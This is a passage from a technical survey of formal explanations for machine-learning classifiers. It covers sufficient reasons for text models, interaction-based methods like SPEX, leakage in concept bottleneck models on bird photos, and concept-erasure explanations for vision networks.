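*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) uses a detector instead of a sample. The detector is a second model that classifies inputs as realistic or unrealistic, and only completions classified as realistic count. For text, the detector could be a language model that accepts every text above a certain probability. The next table shows how using a neural network as the detector affects the complexity of finding a minimum sufficient reason.

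| Classifier | All completions | Only those the detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Decision diagram (a generalized decision tree) | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Neural network | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

The problem becomes this hard for simple classifiers because all the difficulty can lie in the detector. Suppose we want to explain a network's decision on some input. We take a very simple classifier that accepts only this input, and a detector that passes exactly the inputs that the network puts in a different class. A set of features then fails as a reason for the simple classifier exactly when one of its completions passes the detector, which is also exactly when it fails for the network. Explaining the simple classifier is therefore as hard as explaining the network.

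For a neural classifier the complexity class stays the same, because one can build the detector into the network so that it returns the original class for every unrealistic input. Realistic completions thus make explanations more relevant but no easier to find in the worst case. The guarantee may also fail for a text that the detector wrongly rejects, and Amir and colleagues acknowledge that good detectors are hard to build.

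### A formal method for short texts

An early formal method for text restricted each word to replacements with similar meanings. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) studied small networks that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. These networks first turn each word into an embedding, here a list of five numbers, so that words with similar uses are close together. A free word's embedding could move anywhere in the smallest box containing its $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k$ often 15 or 25.

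The method finds a minimum reason under this restriction, not just a subset-minimal one. One of its two algorithms works as follows:

1. Propose a set of words to fix, starting with the empty set.
2. Ask a verifier for a completion that changes the class. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise, record which words the completion changed. Every sufficient reason must fix at least one of them.
4. Propose the smallest set that contains a word from every recorded list, and return to step 2.

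When the algorithm stops, no smaller reason exists, because a smaller set would contain no word from at least one of the recorded lists. The other algorithm searches directly for the largest set of words that can all vary.

La Malfa and colleagues tested 40 texts of 10 to 100 words from each of three collections, using networks with at most about 20,000 parameters. Running times varied widely. For the review "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", the algorithm above took 115 seconds. Adding a fast search for completions that change only a few words reduced this to 10 seconds, and the other algorithm took less than half a second. For one misspelled tweet, the basic version timed out after two hours, the version with the fast search took under three minutes, and the other algorithm took more than 15 minutes.

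The explanations helped find faults. One network wrongly classified the "dreadful" review as negative, and its explanation included "not", which suggests that the network had not handled the double negation correctly. For two other reviews, every sufficient reason contained a proper name, so the decision depended partly on who was involved in the film.

The method provides no guarantee about replacements outside the boxes. The networks learned their embeddings from the same sentiment task, which moves words with the same sentiment closer together. The neighbours of "boring" are likely to be other negative words, so the explanation may not cover a replacement that makes the review positive. The boxes also contain points that correspond to no word, so an explanation may be longer than real replacements would require. La Malfa and colleagues chose bounded changes because allowing arbitrary ones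 would usually make the whole text the only explanation.

### Masks and random samples

A simpler approach replaces every free word with a mask, a special token that stands for a missing word. Each set of words then has a single completion, so the completion check takes one run of the model and the size of the vocabulary no longer matters. Checking every set of words in a 20-token text takes about a million runs, or one second at a microsecond each. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding a minimum reason for a network is NP-complete in this version, compared with $\Sigma_2^p$-complete when the free features can take any value.

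This guarantees the label only for the masked completion. Adding words to a sufficient set can also make it insufficient. Suppose a classifier labels "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive, and gives the same label when only "impress" is visible. If we mask just "never", the remaining words suggest the opposite, and the label may become negative. A procedure that drops words one at a time can therefore end up keeping "never", even though "impress" alone is enough.

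Another approach runs the model on random completions. A sample of 10,000 is usually enough to estimate the share that keeps the class to within one percentage point, however many completions there are, which is the main advantage of sampling for long texts. Reasons that hold for most completions can also be much shorter than those that hold for all of them, and according to *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) there is no limit to the difference. For example, suppose a model accepts a form if at least 250 of its 1,000 boxes are ticked. If every box is ticked, a minimum sufficient reason contains 250 boxes. But a random completion has about 500 ticks, so the empty set is a reason that holds for almost all completions.

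Sampling cannot guarantee that an explanation holds for rare completions. La Malfa and colleagues tested Anchors, the sampling method that also did badly on images, on film reviews. For one type of network, its explanations held for 99.6 percent of random completions on average, but only 12.5 percent of the explanations held throughout the boxes described above. For a second type, none did. Some of these failures may occur at points that don't correspond to any word.

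### Long texts with few interactions

Many popular methods give each word a separate score, which misses combinations such as "never fails". Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, look for these combinations in inputs with up to about 1,000 features. Their method masks different sets of words and records the model's score each time. Suppose the scores for positive sentiment are:

| "never" | "fails" | Score |
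|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 3 |
| masked | visible | $-3$ |
| visible | masked | $-1$ |
| masked | masked | 1 |

Let $a$ be 1 if "never" is visible and $-1$ if it is masked, and define $b$ in the same way for "fails". The score is exactly $a + 2ab$. The largest term, $2ab$, depends on both tokens, and no term depends on "fails" alone.

Any score that depends on which of $n$ words are visible can be written as a sum of this kind, called its Fourier transform, with one term for each of the $2^n$ sets of words. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and that these involve few words, usually fewer than five. It chooses its masks so that the results give the totals of a few hundred groups of terms. If a group contains only one large term, further masks can identify the term's words, because changing whether a word is visible reverses the term's sign exactly when the term contains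 that word. Testing the words one by one would take $n$ rounds, but an error-correcting code reduces this to a multiple of $\log n$.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 features, and the formula implies about 30,000 for 1,000. A text of 1,000 words contains more than eight trillion sets of five words, so listing them all would be infeasible.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by a factor of about ten by making one more assumption, that if a group of words has a large term, the smaller groups inside it will too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, this was true more than 80 percent of the time for groups with one word removed. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so the method trains a group of trees to predict the model's scores and then reads the terms off the trees. A formula with about 200 terms was enough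 to match the trees' accuracy. The method can then use this formula instead of the model to find the most influential words, which makes the subset search manageable even for reviews of 256 to 512 words.

Both methods replace the guarantee with a good average fit. Kang and colleagues measure how well the formula predicts the model's scores on 10,000 random masks, which hide about half the words. A good result does not rule out large errors on particular masks, and the test does not cover texts in which other words replace the missing ones. Most texts with half their words missing are also unrealistic.

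The assumption of few interactions can also fail completely. If the clique classifier treats a masked token as naming no node, it accepts a masked version of an accepted text only when all $n$ tokens are visible. Its formula then has $2^n$ equally small terms. For a text of 100 tokens, random masking would almost certainly never produce the one version the classifier accepts.

Even 20,000 runs are expensive for a very long input. Anthropic lists a price of $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, so explaining one answer about a million-token document would cost $200,000, or about $20,000 with the tenfold saving. With 100 features, each would be a passage of 10,000 tokens, roughly 25 pages. Grouping tokens into sentences or passages has the same drawback as grouping pixels into blocks, because the explanation does not show which part of a group mattered. Features inside the model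 offer a different way to choose the units.

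## A bird classifier that decides from named attributes

A photograph of a bird contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, but a birdwatcher can describe the bird with a few dozen attributes, such as the colour of its wings and the shape of its beak. Concept bottleneck models use such attributes to classify the bird in two steps. The first part, the encoder, predicts from the photo which attributes on a fixed list the bird has. The second part, the head, receives only these predictions and chooses a species. An explanation can then use the attributes, usually called concepts, as its features.

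In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this design on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. For each photo, a crowdworker had answered yes or no for 312 attributes. The answers were inconsistent, since one worker might call a belly red and another reddish-brown, so the researchers gave all photos of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote. If more than half of the crow photos were marked "black wings", every crow counted as having black wings. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had.

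The encoder was a standard image network and the head a single linear layer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training them with an ordinary network that used no concepts:

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and head separately | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Encoder first, then the head on its predictions | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Both together | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | |

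### Attributes and groups of attributes

With 112 yes/no attributes, there are $2^{112}$ sets to search, about $5 \times 10^{33}$. But many attributes belong together, such as the possible colours of the wing. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists 28 groups for the 112 attributes, while *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts 27 that are relevant to its experiments. Treating each of the 28 groups as one feature leaves $2^{28}$ sets, or about 268 million.

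For an arbitrary head, grouping makes the subset search feasible but not the completion check, because each group has several possible values and brute force has to try all their combinations. If every bird has exactly one value per group, the number of possible descriptions is at most $4^{28}$, or about $7.2 \times 10^{16}$, which occurs when every group has four values. Running a head on all of them would take 2,300 years at a microsecond each.

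### Explaining a linear head

The head in the bird experiment is linear, which makes the completion check easy. It scores each species by adding up the weights of the attributes that are present, and chooses the species with the highest score. Suppose it labels a photo as a cardinal, and one rival species is the summer tanager. The cardinal's lead over the tanager is also a weighted sum of the attributes, so we can calculate how much the lead would shrink if one attribute changed. A set of attributes is sufficient against the tanager exactly when the possible losses from all the other attributes add up to less than the lead.

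We can therefore find a minimum reason by sorting the attributes by loss, as for the linear models in the first section. This would be almost as fast for 10,000 attributes, because the speed depends on the head being simple, not on $n$ being small. If the head were a neural network with the same attributes as input, the completion check would again be coNP-complete in general.

However, the results of Barceló and colleagues are for two classes, and the bird head has 200. A reason must hold against 199 rivals at once. Suppose there are two rivals, the cardinal leads each by 5 points, and changing an attribute would reduce its leads as follows:

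| Attribute | Lead over the tanager | Lead over the pyrrhuloxia |
|---|---|---|
| Crest | $-4$ | 0 |
| Red breast | 0 | $-4$ |
| Thick bill | $-3$ | $-3$ |

Sorting selects the crest to rule out the tanager and the red breast to rule out the pyrrhuloxia, so the resulting reason has two attributes. But the thick bill alone is enough, because each rival can then gain at most 4 points.

If the number of species can grow, finding a minimum reason is NP-hard even for a linear head. The proof reduces from the hitting set problem, which also came up for the bank's table of past decisions. In the reduction, every attribute is absent from the photo, and the predicted species always scores 0. Each list of items to choose from becomes a rival species, whose score is the number of listed attributes that are present, minus the length of the list, plus one half. This score is positive only if all the listed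 attributes are present, so a reason must fix at least one attribute from each list to rule out every rival.

For 200 species and 28 groups, we can find an exact minimum. A group's loss against another species is the most that changing the group's value could reduce the predicted species' lead over that species. To check a set of groups, we add up their losses against each of the 199 other species and compare each total with the corresponding lead. If we go through the 268 million sets in an order that changes one group at a time, we need about 53 billion additions, which take roughly a minute at a billion steps a second. A small $n$ helps here only because the linear head makes each check easy.

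So far we have assumed that the head receives a yes or no for each attribute. When Koh and colleagues trained the head on the encoder's predictions, it received a raw score for each attribute, which can be any real number. If free attributes may take any score, a large enough value can overturn any lead, so a reason must fix every attribute whose weight differs between the predicted species and some rival. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that setting an attribute's probability to exactly 0 or 1 would require an infinite raw score. Koh and colleagues used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores in the training data to represent "absent" and "present". An explanation could let free attributes vary between these limits, but its length would then depend on the limits chosen, just as the length of a pixel explanation depends on the perturbation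 radius.

### A vocabulary with one feature

We can turn any classifier into a concept bottleneck model with a single concept. For an ordinary bird classifier, the encoder is the whole classifier, the only concept is "the species that the classifier outputs", and the head passes this value on unchanged. Then $n$ is 1 and there are only two sets of features to check. The concept by itself is a sufficient reason for every decision, and a minimum one unless the classifier always gives the same answer. The resulting explanation, that the classifier labels the bird a cardinal because its output is "cardinal", meets the formal definition but does not explain the decision.

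The definition allows such empty explanations because it covers only how the head depends on the concepts. All the difficulty of recognizing a cardinal is now in the encoder, whose input in the bird experiment is 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. Finding the pixels that guarantee the concept "cardinal" is the same problem as finding the pixels that guarantee the class in the original classifier.

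A longer list of concepts can hide the same trick. Eight yes/no concepts are enough to give each of 200 species its own code. The 112 bird attributes can also work as a code, since all photos of a species have the same attribute labels. An encoder could recognize the species first and then look up its attributes. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model could predict every attribute correctly without examining any of them in the photo. The explanation "red breast and crest" would then give no more information about the photo than the label "cardinal".

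For a concept explanation to say more than the decision itself, further conditions have to hold:

- **Each concept tracks what its name says.** The lookup encoder fails this condition, because it would report a red breast even if a leaf covered the bird's breast.
- **The head uses nothing beyond what the names say.** If the value for "red breast" also contains information about the background, an explanation that mentions only the breast leaves out part of what determined the decision.
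- **People can check the encoder.** They must be able to compare a concept's value with the photo without first deciding on the species. The one-feature vocabulary meets the other two conditions, since its concept is exactly what its name says and the head uses nothing else. It fails this one, because checking whether "cardinal" is correct means classifying the bird.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw similar requirements from the philosophy of science. They argue that an explanation should make testable predictions and be hard to modify when new data contradict it. An explanation that names the red breast predicts that the concept's value will fall if we blur the breast, while one that only repeats the output makes no testable prediction.

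None of these conditions depends on $n$, so we need experiments to find out whether a model meets them.

### Leakage through numerical values

Most concept bottleneck models give the head a number for each concept, such as a probability of 0.9, instead of a yes or no. These numbers are called soft concepts, and rounding them to yes or no gives hard concepts. Leakage is information in the number about anything other than the named concept. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these concepts cannot distinguish them. But if the encoder gives "fur" a slightly higher value for cats and "tail" a slightly higher value for dogs, the head can tell the animals apart by comparing the two numbers.

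A sufficient reason for this decision would have to include values such as "fur at 0.90 and tail at 0.85". If we round the values first, we are explaining a different classifier, which cannot tell cats from dogs.

Leakage can occur even if the encoder is trained without any knowledge of the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images. They trained an encoder on just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a head to decide from its outputs whether the digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so the head should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time. The encoder's values depend on how close an image comes to counting as a 4 or a 5, which varies among the other digits.

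Training both parts together directly rewards the encoder for passing on extra information. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. The model had concepts for only the first two. These two concepts agree half the time, which determines the answer. Otherwise the head has to guess, so yes/no concepts allow 75 percent accuracy. The soft model reached more than 90 percent. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) states that removing concepts should significantly reduce a model's accuracy. This model remained accurate without the third concept because the other two also carried the information it would have provided.

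Havasi and colleagues compared soft and hard models on the bird photos. The weight in the table is the importance, during training, of predicting concepts correctly relative to predicting species correctly.

| Model | All 112 attributes correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, trained separately | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, trained together, weight 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, trained together, weight 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
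| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, attributes predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The third row uses the same weight as Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bird model. The figure of 0.1 percent does not by itself prove Havasi and colleagues' view that such a model could still identify the species only through leakage. Koh and colleagues' model has an average attribute error of 3.1 percent, or three or four wrong attributes per photo, and a head may still recognize a species despite a few mistakes. The stronger evidence for leakage is that soft models whose heads were trained on the encoder's outputs became less accurate when Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted attributes with correct ones, and still made mistakes when all the attributes were correct.

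Saralajew and colleagues measured leakage more directly. They trained a new linear classifier to predict the species from a model's concept scores alone, and compared its accuracy with the model's. They tested an ordinary concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model, which gives the head a short list of numbers for each concept as well as the score that users see. They trained each model once with the shared attribute list of each species and once with the crowdworkers' original answers for each photo.

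| Model and attribute labels | Model's own accuracy | From its scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary, per photo | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding, per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Embedding, per photo | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

In the last row, about 15 percentage points of the model's accuracy come from information that its visible scores do not contain. Rounding the scores to yes/no values (hard concepts) prevents information from leaking through the decimal places and removes another 13 points. With one list per species, however, rounding makes almost no difference, because the model can still use the lookup trick of identifying the species from its yes/no list.

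A probe like this measures leakage by its effect on accuracy. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a measure based on information theory.

### Concepts that mean nothing

If concept values carry enough extra information, the names may not matter. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with random concepts. They used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and drew random planes through the space of pixel values. A concept was true if the image lay on one side of its plane and false otherwise. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

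| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that read the pixels directly reached 99 percent. High accuracy therefore does not show that a model's concepts are meaningful, especially if it has many. A useful comparison for any concept bottleneck model is the same model with an equal number of random concepts.

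Linear algebra explains why soft concepts can match the original network so closely. Suppose the encoder's last layer contains 512 numbers, and each concept score is a randomly weighted sum of them. Then 512 scores almost certainly determine all the original numbers. Although these scores are meaningless, a linear head that uses them can calculate anything that a linear head on the original layer could.

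Concepts with sensible names can behave similarly. Some models avoid the need for labelled attributes by scoring each concept with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that such a model with all 312 bird attributes identified the species with 75.8 percent accuracy, although its concept accuracy was only 24.4 percent.

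*VLG-CBM* (2024) proposes limiting the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class. This leaves less room for leakage and makes explanations shorter. If every species has at most five such concepts, the difference between two species' scores depends on at most ten, so a reason that rules out one rival needs at most ten concepts.

But a low count of effective concepts does not guarantee that the concepts mean anything. In the digit experiment, five random soft concepts were enough for 80.6 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent. The one-feature vocabulary has one effective concept, so it would score better on this measure than any useful list of attributes. A limit on effective concepts helps only if something else ensures that the concepts match their names.

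### Whether the attributes track their names

The bird models' accuracy of about 95 to 97 percent on attributes measures how well their predictions match the shared list for the species, not the photo. Saralajew and colleagues found that the shared lists agree with the crowdworkers' answers for individual photos in only about 82 percent of cases. For example, a bird's legs may be hidden, or a female may look different from most photos of her species. A model that identified only what is visible should therefore agree with the shared lists about 82 percent of the time. To score much higher, it has to predict what is typical of the species.

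Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the species from the crowdworkers' answers for each photo. The best one was right for 37.5 percent of the photos, about half the usual accuracy of concept bottleneck models on this data. This is not a strict limit, because the answers contain mistakes and an encoder may notice shades of colour that a yes or no cannot express. But the gap is so large that concept bottleneck models must be using information that the answers do not contain.

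Much of it seems to come from other parts of the photo. Saralajew and colleagues built encoders that calculate each attribute from a single square patch, so that the score for wing colour, for instance, cannot combine information from the whole image. They then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores:

| Patch size in pixels | Attributes correct | Species from scores |
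|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The 33-pixel version carries roughly as much information about the species as the human answers do. Training it together with a head raised species accuracy to 55 percent but reduced attribute accuracy to 71 percent. The encoders differ in more than patch size, so the comparison does not exactly isolate the effect of patch size.

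Small patches do not ensure that the encoder looks at the right part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues located the patch that produced each attribute's score and checked whether it was near the corresponding body part. It was in the following share of cases:

| Body part | Trained with species lists | Trained with labels per photo |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
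| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

With species lists, the encoder often predicted attributes of the body, wings and tail from the head. This works well when every photo of a species has the same labels, because many species have a very distinctive head. An explanation may therefore mention yellow wings when the encoder predicted that attribute from the shape of the beak.

Saralajew and colleagues tested the concept embedding model by blurring the body part that an attribute describes. The attribute's score, which lies between 0 and 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, about twice as much as when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19 percent of cases, and someone looking at the scores could not have told why.

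More supervision of the final answer does not necessarily correct wrong concepts. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) studies systems that learn concepts only from the outcomes of known logical rules. For example, if a rule checks only whether two attributes agree, reversing the meaning of both leaves every outcome unchanged. Gao and Jiang prove that training can settle on wrong concepts even when only the correct ones satisfy all the rules.

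### Correcting concepts and reducing leakage

The main practical argument for concept bottleneck models is that people can correct them. If the encoder mistakes a shadow for a black wing, a user can change the attribute, and the head recomputes the classification. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the correct attribute values, which substantially improved accuracy for the bird models whose parts they had trained separately. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that correcting about 20 groups of bird attributes helps as much as correcting almost 90 attributes one by one, so grouping saves effort here too.

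The bird results probably overstate the benefit, because the corrections also come from the species lists. Each species has its own list, so correcting every group nearly tells the model the species. Koh and colleagues correct only attributes that are visible in the photo, but they acknowledge that the results are still optimistic.

The second experiment, on knee X-rays, is more convincing. Radiologists assessed ten features, such as bone spurs and the width of the joint space, separately for each image. The model grades arthritis from 0 to 3, and correcting just two features reduced its typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Radiologists also use these features to assign the grade, so it makes sense for the decision to depend on them.

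Concepts can also make a model less dependent on irrelevant details, such as the background of a photo. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in the same kind of place during training but in a different one during testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species 63 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the best concept bottleneck models. Each attribute occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it.

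Leakage can be reduced without losing much accuracy. The model in the last row of Havasi and colleagues' table has an encoder that predicts the attributes one after another, using its earlier predictions, so it can learn that certain attributes rarely occur together. The head receives only yes/no values. This model identified 81.7 percent of species, one point below the best soft model, and it improved when users corrected its attributes. Training on one graphics processor takes more than four hours instead of about one.

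The improvement has two drawbacks for explanations. The head is now a neural network with 200 hidden neurons, so sorting weights no longer gives a minimum reason. Predicting attributes from each other may also lead the encoder to predict attributes typical of a species instead of those the photo shows. The attribute accuracy of 81.4 percent does not rule this out, because it is again measured against the species lists.

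Havasi and colleagues also propose a side channel, a set of additional yes/no concepts without names, for information that the named ones miss. Users can leave it out when they need a complete explanation. To measure how much the named concepts cover, they use the ratio

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)},$$

where $I$ is the amount of information about the class $y$ that is contained in the concepts $c$ alone, or in the concepts and the image $x$ together. If $C$ is 1, the image adds nothing to the concepts. The bird attributes reach this value, but only because the species lists make them look complete. The human answers for individual photos, which allow just 37.5 percent accuracy, suggest that much is missing.

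According to Saralajew and colleagues, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need some leakage to be accurate and to respond well to corrections, provided that the leaked information stays in the right place. This is reasonable if the aim is a model that people can work with. A sufficient reason is a stricter standard, because the named attributes must guarantee the decision, and they don't if the decision also depends on leaked information.

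Labelling the concepts takes a lot of work. The bird photos needed 312 answers each, almost 3.7 million in total. Koh and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to read each of the 112 attributes from the ordinary network after it had been trained. These classifiers had an error rate of 9.3 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for the encoders trained on the attributes from the start.

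## Explaining existing vision models with 150 to 300 named concepts

Attributes could explain the bird classifier's decisions because its encoder had learned to predict those attributes. Most image classifiers have no layer of named attributes, so Canizales and colleagues define sufficient reasons over concepts for such models. They tested CLIP with a vocabulary of 150 concepts, two versions of the network ResNet18 with 300, and two versions of the older network VGG19 with 200. For both ResNet18 and VGG19, one version sorts photos of animals and objects into ten classes, and the other sorts satellite images into ten kinds of landscape.

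### From an image to a list of concepts

The method has four steps:

1. **Split the model.** The encoder turns an image into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and the head turns the embedding into a class.
2. **Find a direction for each concept.** CLIP can turn texts into vectors as well as images. For the concept "harbour", the method inserts the word into dozens of captions, such as "a blurry photo of a harbour", and averages their vectors.
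3. **Connect the two models.** A linear map, fitted on training images, translates the classifier's embeddings into CLIP's space. A second one translates them back.
4. **Erase concepts.** The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the concept's direction and the image's vector. Erasing the concept means changing the vector so that this strength becomes zero. The head then classifies the changed vector.

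The fourth step is harder than it looks because concepts overlap. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, "harbour" is the direction $(1, 0)$, "sea" is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the image is $(1, 0.5)$. If we measure scores by the dot product, both concepts have a score of 1. Removing the harbour part leaves $(0, 0.5)$, which also reduces the score for "sea" to 0.4. To keep the score for "sea" at 1, we have to move the image to $(0, 1.25)$.

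Canizales and colleagues propose a method, orthogonal erasure, that makes this correction for any number of concepts. It finds the vector closest to the original $z$ that has a score of zero for every erased concept and the original score for every other. If the columns of $C$ are the concept directions and $t$ lists the desired scores, the result is

$$r = z - C\,(C^\top C)^{+}\,(C^\top z - t),$$

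where $^+$ stands for the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when the directions are independent. CLIP's vectors have 512 entries, so at most 512 directions can be independent. With a longer vocabulary, some scores would follow from others, and it would no longer be possible to erase every combination of concepts exactly.

They compare this with two existing methods. SpLiCE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few concepts and leaves out the ones to be erased. LEACE uses training data to find the smallest change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

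### The completion check with 300 concepts

A set of concepts is a sufficient reason if the class stays the same no matter which of the other concepts, if any, are erased. Each of these other concepts is either kept or erased, so $D = 2$. If a reason contains 2 of 300 concepts, there are $2^{298}$ completions, or about $5 \times 10^{89}$, far too many to check by brute force.

To avoid this search, Canizales and colleagues assume that the head is monotonic, meaning that if it gives the original class with some concepts erased, restoring any of them never changes the class. Under this assumption, we can check a candidate set with a single run of the head, by erasing every other concept and seeing whether the class stays the same.

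To prove this, first suppose the set is sufficient. Then this pattern gets the original class, because it is one of the completions. Conversely, suppose this pattern gets the original class. We can reach any other completion from it by restoring free concepts one at a time, and by assumption no step changes the class, so every completion gets the original class.

The assumption fails if the image contains evidence for another class. Suppose the head labels an image "ship" rather than "truck" when the following total is positive:

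| Part of the total | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant | $-1$ |
| Sea, if kept | $+2$ |
| Harbour, if kept | $+2$ |
| Road, if kept | $-2$ |

With all three concepts the total is 1, so the classifier labels the image a ship. Keeping only "sea" also gives a total of 1, so {sea} passes the quick check. But restoring "road" lowers the total to $-1$, which changes the label to truck. The only minimum sufficient reason is {sea, harbour}, although the quick check would accept either concept alone.

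### How often the assumption holds

Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption on up to 50 of the most widely applicable explanations for each of several groups of images. They took five images per explanation, restored ten random concepts one after another, and ran the head each time. The class survived in the following share of runs, all with orthogonal erasure:

| Images | Model | Class survived |
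|---|---|---|
| Deer | CLIP | 87.8% |
| Cars | ResNet18 | 72.2% |
| Annual crops | ResNet18 | 70.9% |
| Cats | VGG19 | 75.3% |
| Annual crops | VGG19 | 98.9% |
| Trucks, misclassified | ResNet18 | 65.5% |
| Rivers, misclassified as annual crops | ResNet18 | 52.5% |
| Lakes, misclassified as pasture | VGG19 | 99.1% |

They conclude that the guarantee holds in a probabilistic sense. That conclusion is generous for rivers, where restoring a few concepts changed the class almost half the time. A single failure proves that a set is not a sufficient reason for that image. For cars, at least 28 percent of the tested explanation-image pairs would be wrong under the full definition, even if the failures were concentrated in as few pairs as possible.

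Canizales and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by staying close to the pattern where nearly everything is erased, because they expected most violations there. A completion chosen at random would restore about half of the free concepts, so it would resemble the original image and probably keep its class.

Contrastive explanations depend less on the monotonicity assumption. When we look for a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the class, one run is enough to check a candidate correctly, for the same reason as in the loan program. But dropping concepts one at a time still relies on the assumption. Without it, we can end up with a larger set than necessary, as we could with masked words.

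### An exact check for linear heads

With orthogonal erasure, the exponential check is unnecessary, even without assuming monotonicity, if the head is a single linear layer and nothing rescales the vector after the erasure. The formula for $r$ subtracts a separate term for each erased concept, and the map back to the classifier's space is linear apart from a constant. The predicted class's lead over a rival is therefore a sum of fixed contributions, as in the ship example.

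We can then find the worst completion for each rival class by adding up contributions, as for the linear bird head. With ten classes, nine such sums replace the $2^{298}$ runs, and we would reject {sea} in the example.

Canizales and colleagues define their explanations for arbitrary heads and use the quick check throughout. The exact check would take little more computation for their ResNet18 and VGG19 models, whose last layer is linear. The exact check would not work for LEACE, because the effect of erasing one concept can depend on which others are erased with it.

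### Three ways to search, and their limits

With 300 concepts, there are $2^{300}$ sets to consider, even if each one is quick to check. Canizales and colleagues use three search methods and limit each run to ten hours. A run covers up to 700 images on which the model behaves the same way, such as all the images of cars that it classifies correctly.

The exhaustive method tests single concepts and then pairs, a total of 45,150 sets for a vocabulary of 300. With orthogonal erasure or SpLiCE, it took 1.5 to 2 hours for 700 images. Including triples would raise the number of sets to 4.5 million and the time to about a week.

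The second method proposes one set of concepts after another, like the method that La Malfa and colleagues used for short texts. If a set passes the quick check, the method shrinks it to a subset-minimal reason. If the set fails, the method shrinks the concepts outside it to a new contrastive explanation, which guides the next proposal. The method stops after 250 proposals, which usually took less than a second per image with orthogonal erasure or SpLiCE.

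The third method starts from the results of the second and tries every explanation found for one image on all the others. It is slower, averaging five hours with orthogonal erasure, but finds many more explanations that apply to several images.

### Hundreds of reasons for one image

With orthogonal erasure, the three methods found the following average numbers of sufficient reasons per image, as judged by the quick check:

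| Images | Up to pairs | 250 proposals | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, ResNet18 | 216 | 43 | 548 |
| Misclassified trucks, ResNet18 | 614 | 29 | 88 |
| Cats, VGG19 | 167 | 63 | 714 |
| Lakes misclassified as pasture, VGG19 | 4 | 195 | 10,234 |

A person can't read 548 explanations of why a photo was labelled "car", so Canizales and colleagues look for a few explanations that together cover a whole group of images. For each of the four groups in the table, at least one erasure method needed five explanations or fewer to cover every image. The other methods usually needed no more than ten.

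Images are more likely to share a reason when each has hundreds of them, which makes this result less surprising. But explanations covered fewer images when several behaviours were mixed, so they are at least partly specific to a class.

To see whether the explanations generalize, Canizales and colleagues split the images of a behaviour in two and compared the most frequent explanations in each half. In most cases, the top five overlapped much more than expected by chance. This shows that the procedure gives consistent results on similar images, but not that the explanations are correct, because an error in the concept directions would affect both halves alike.

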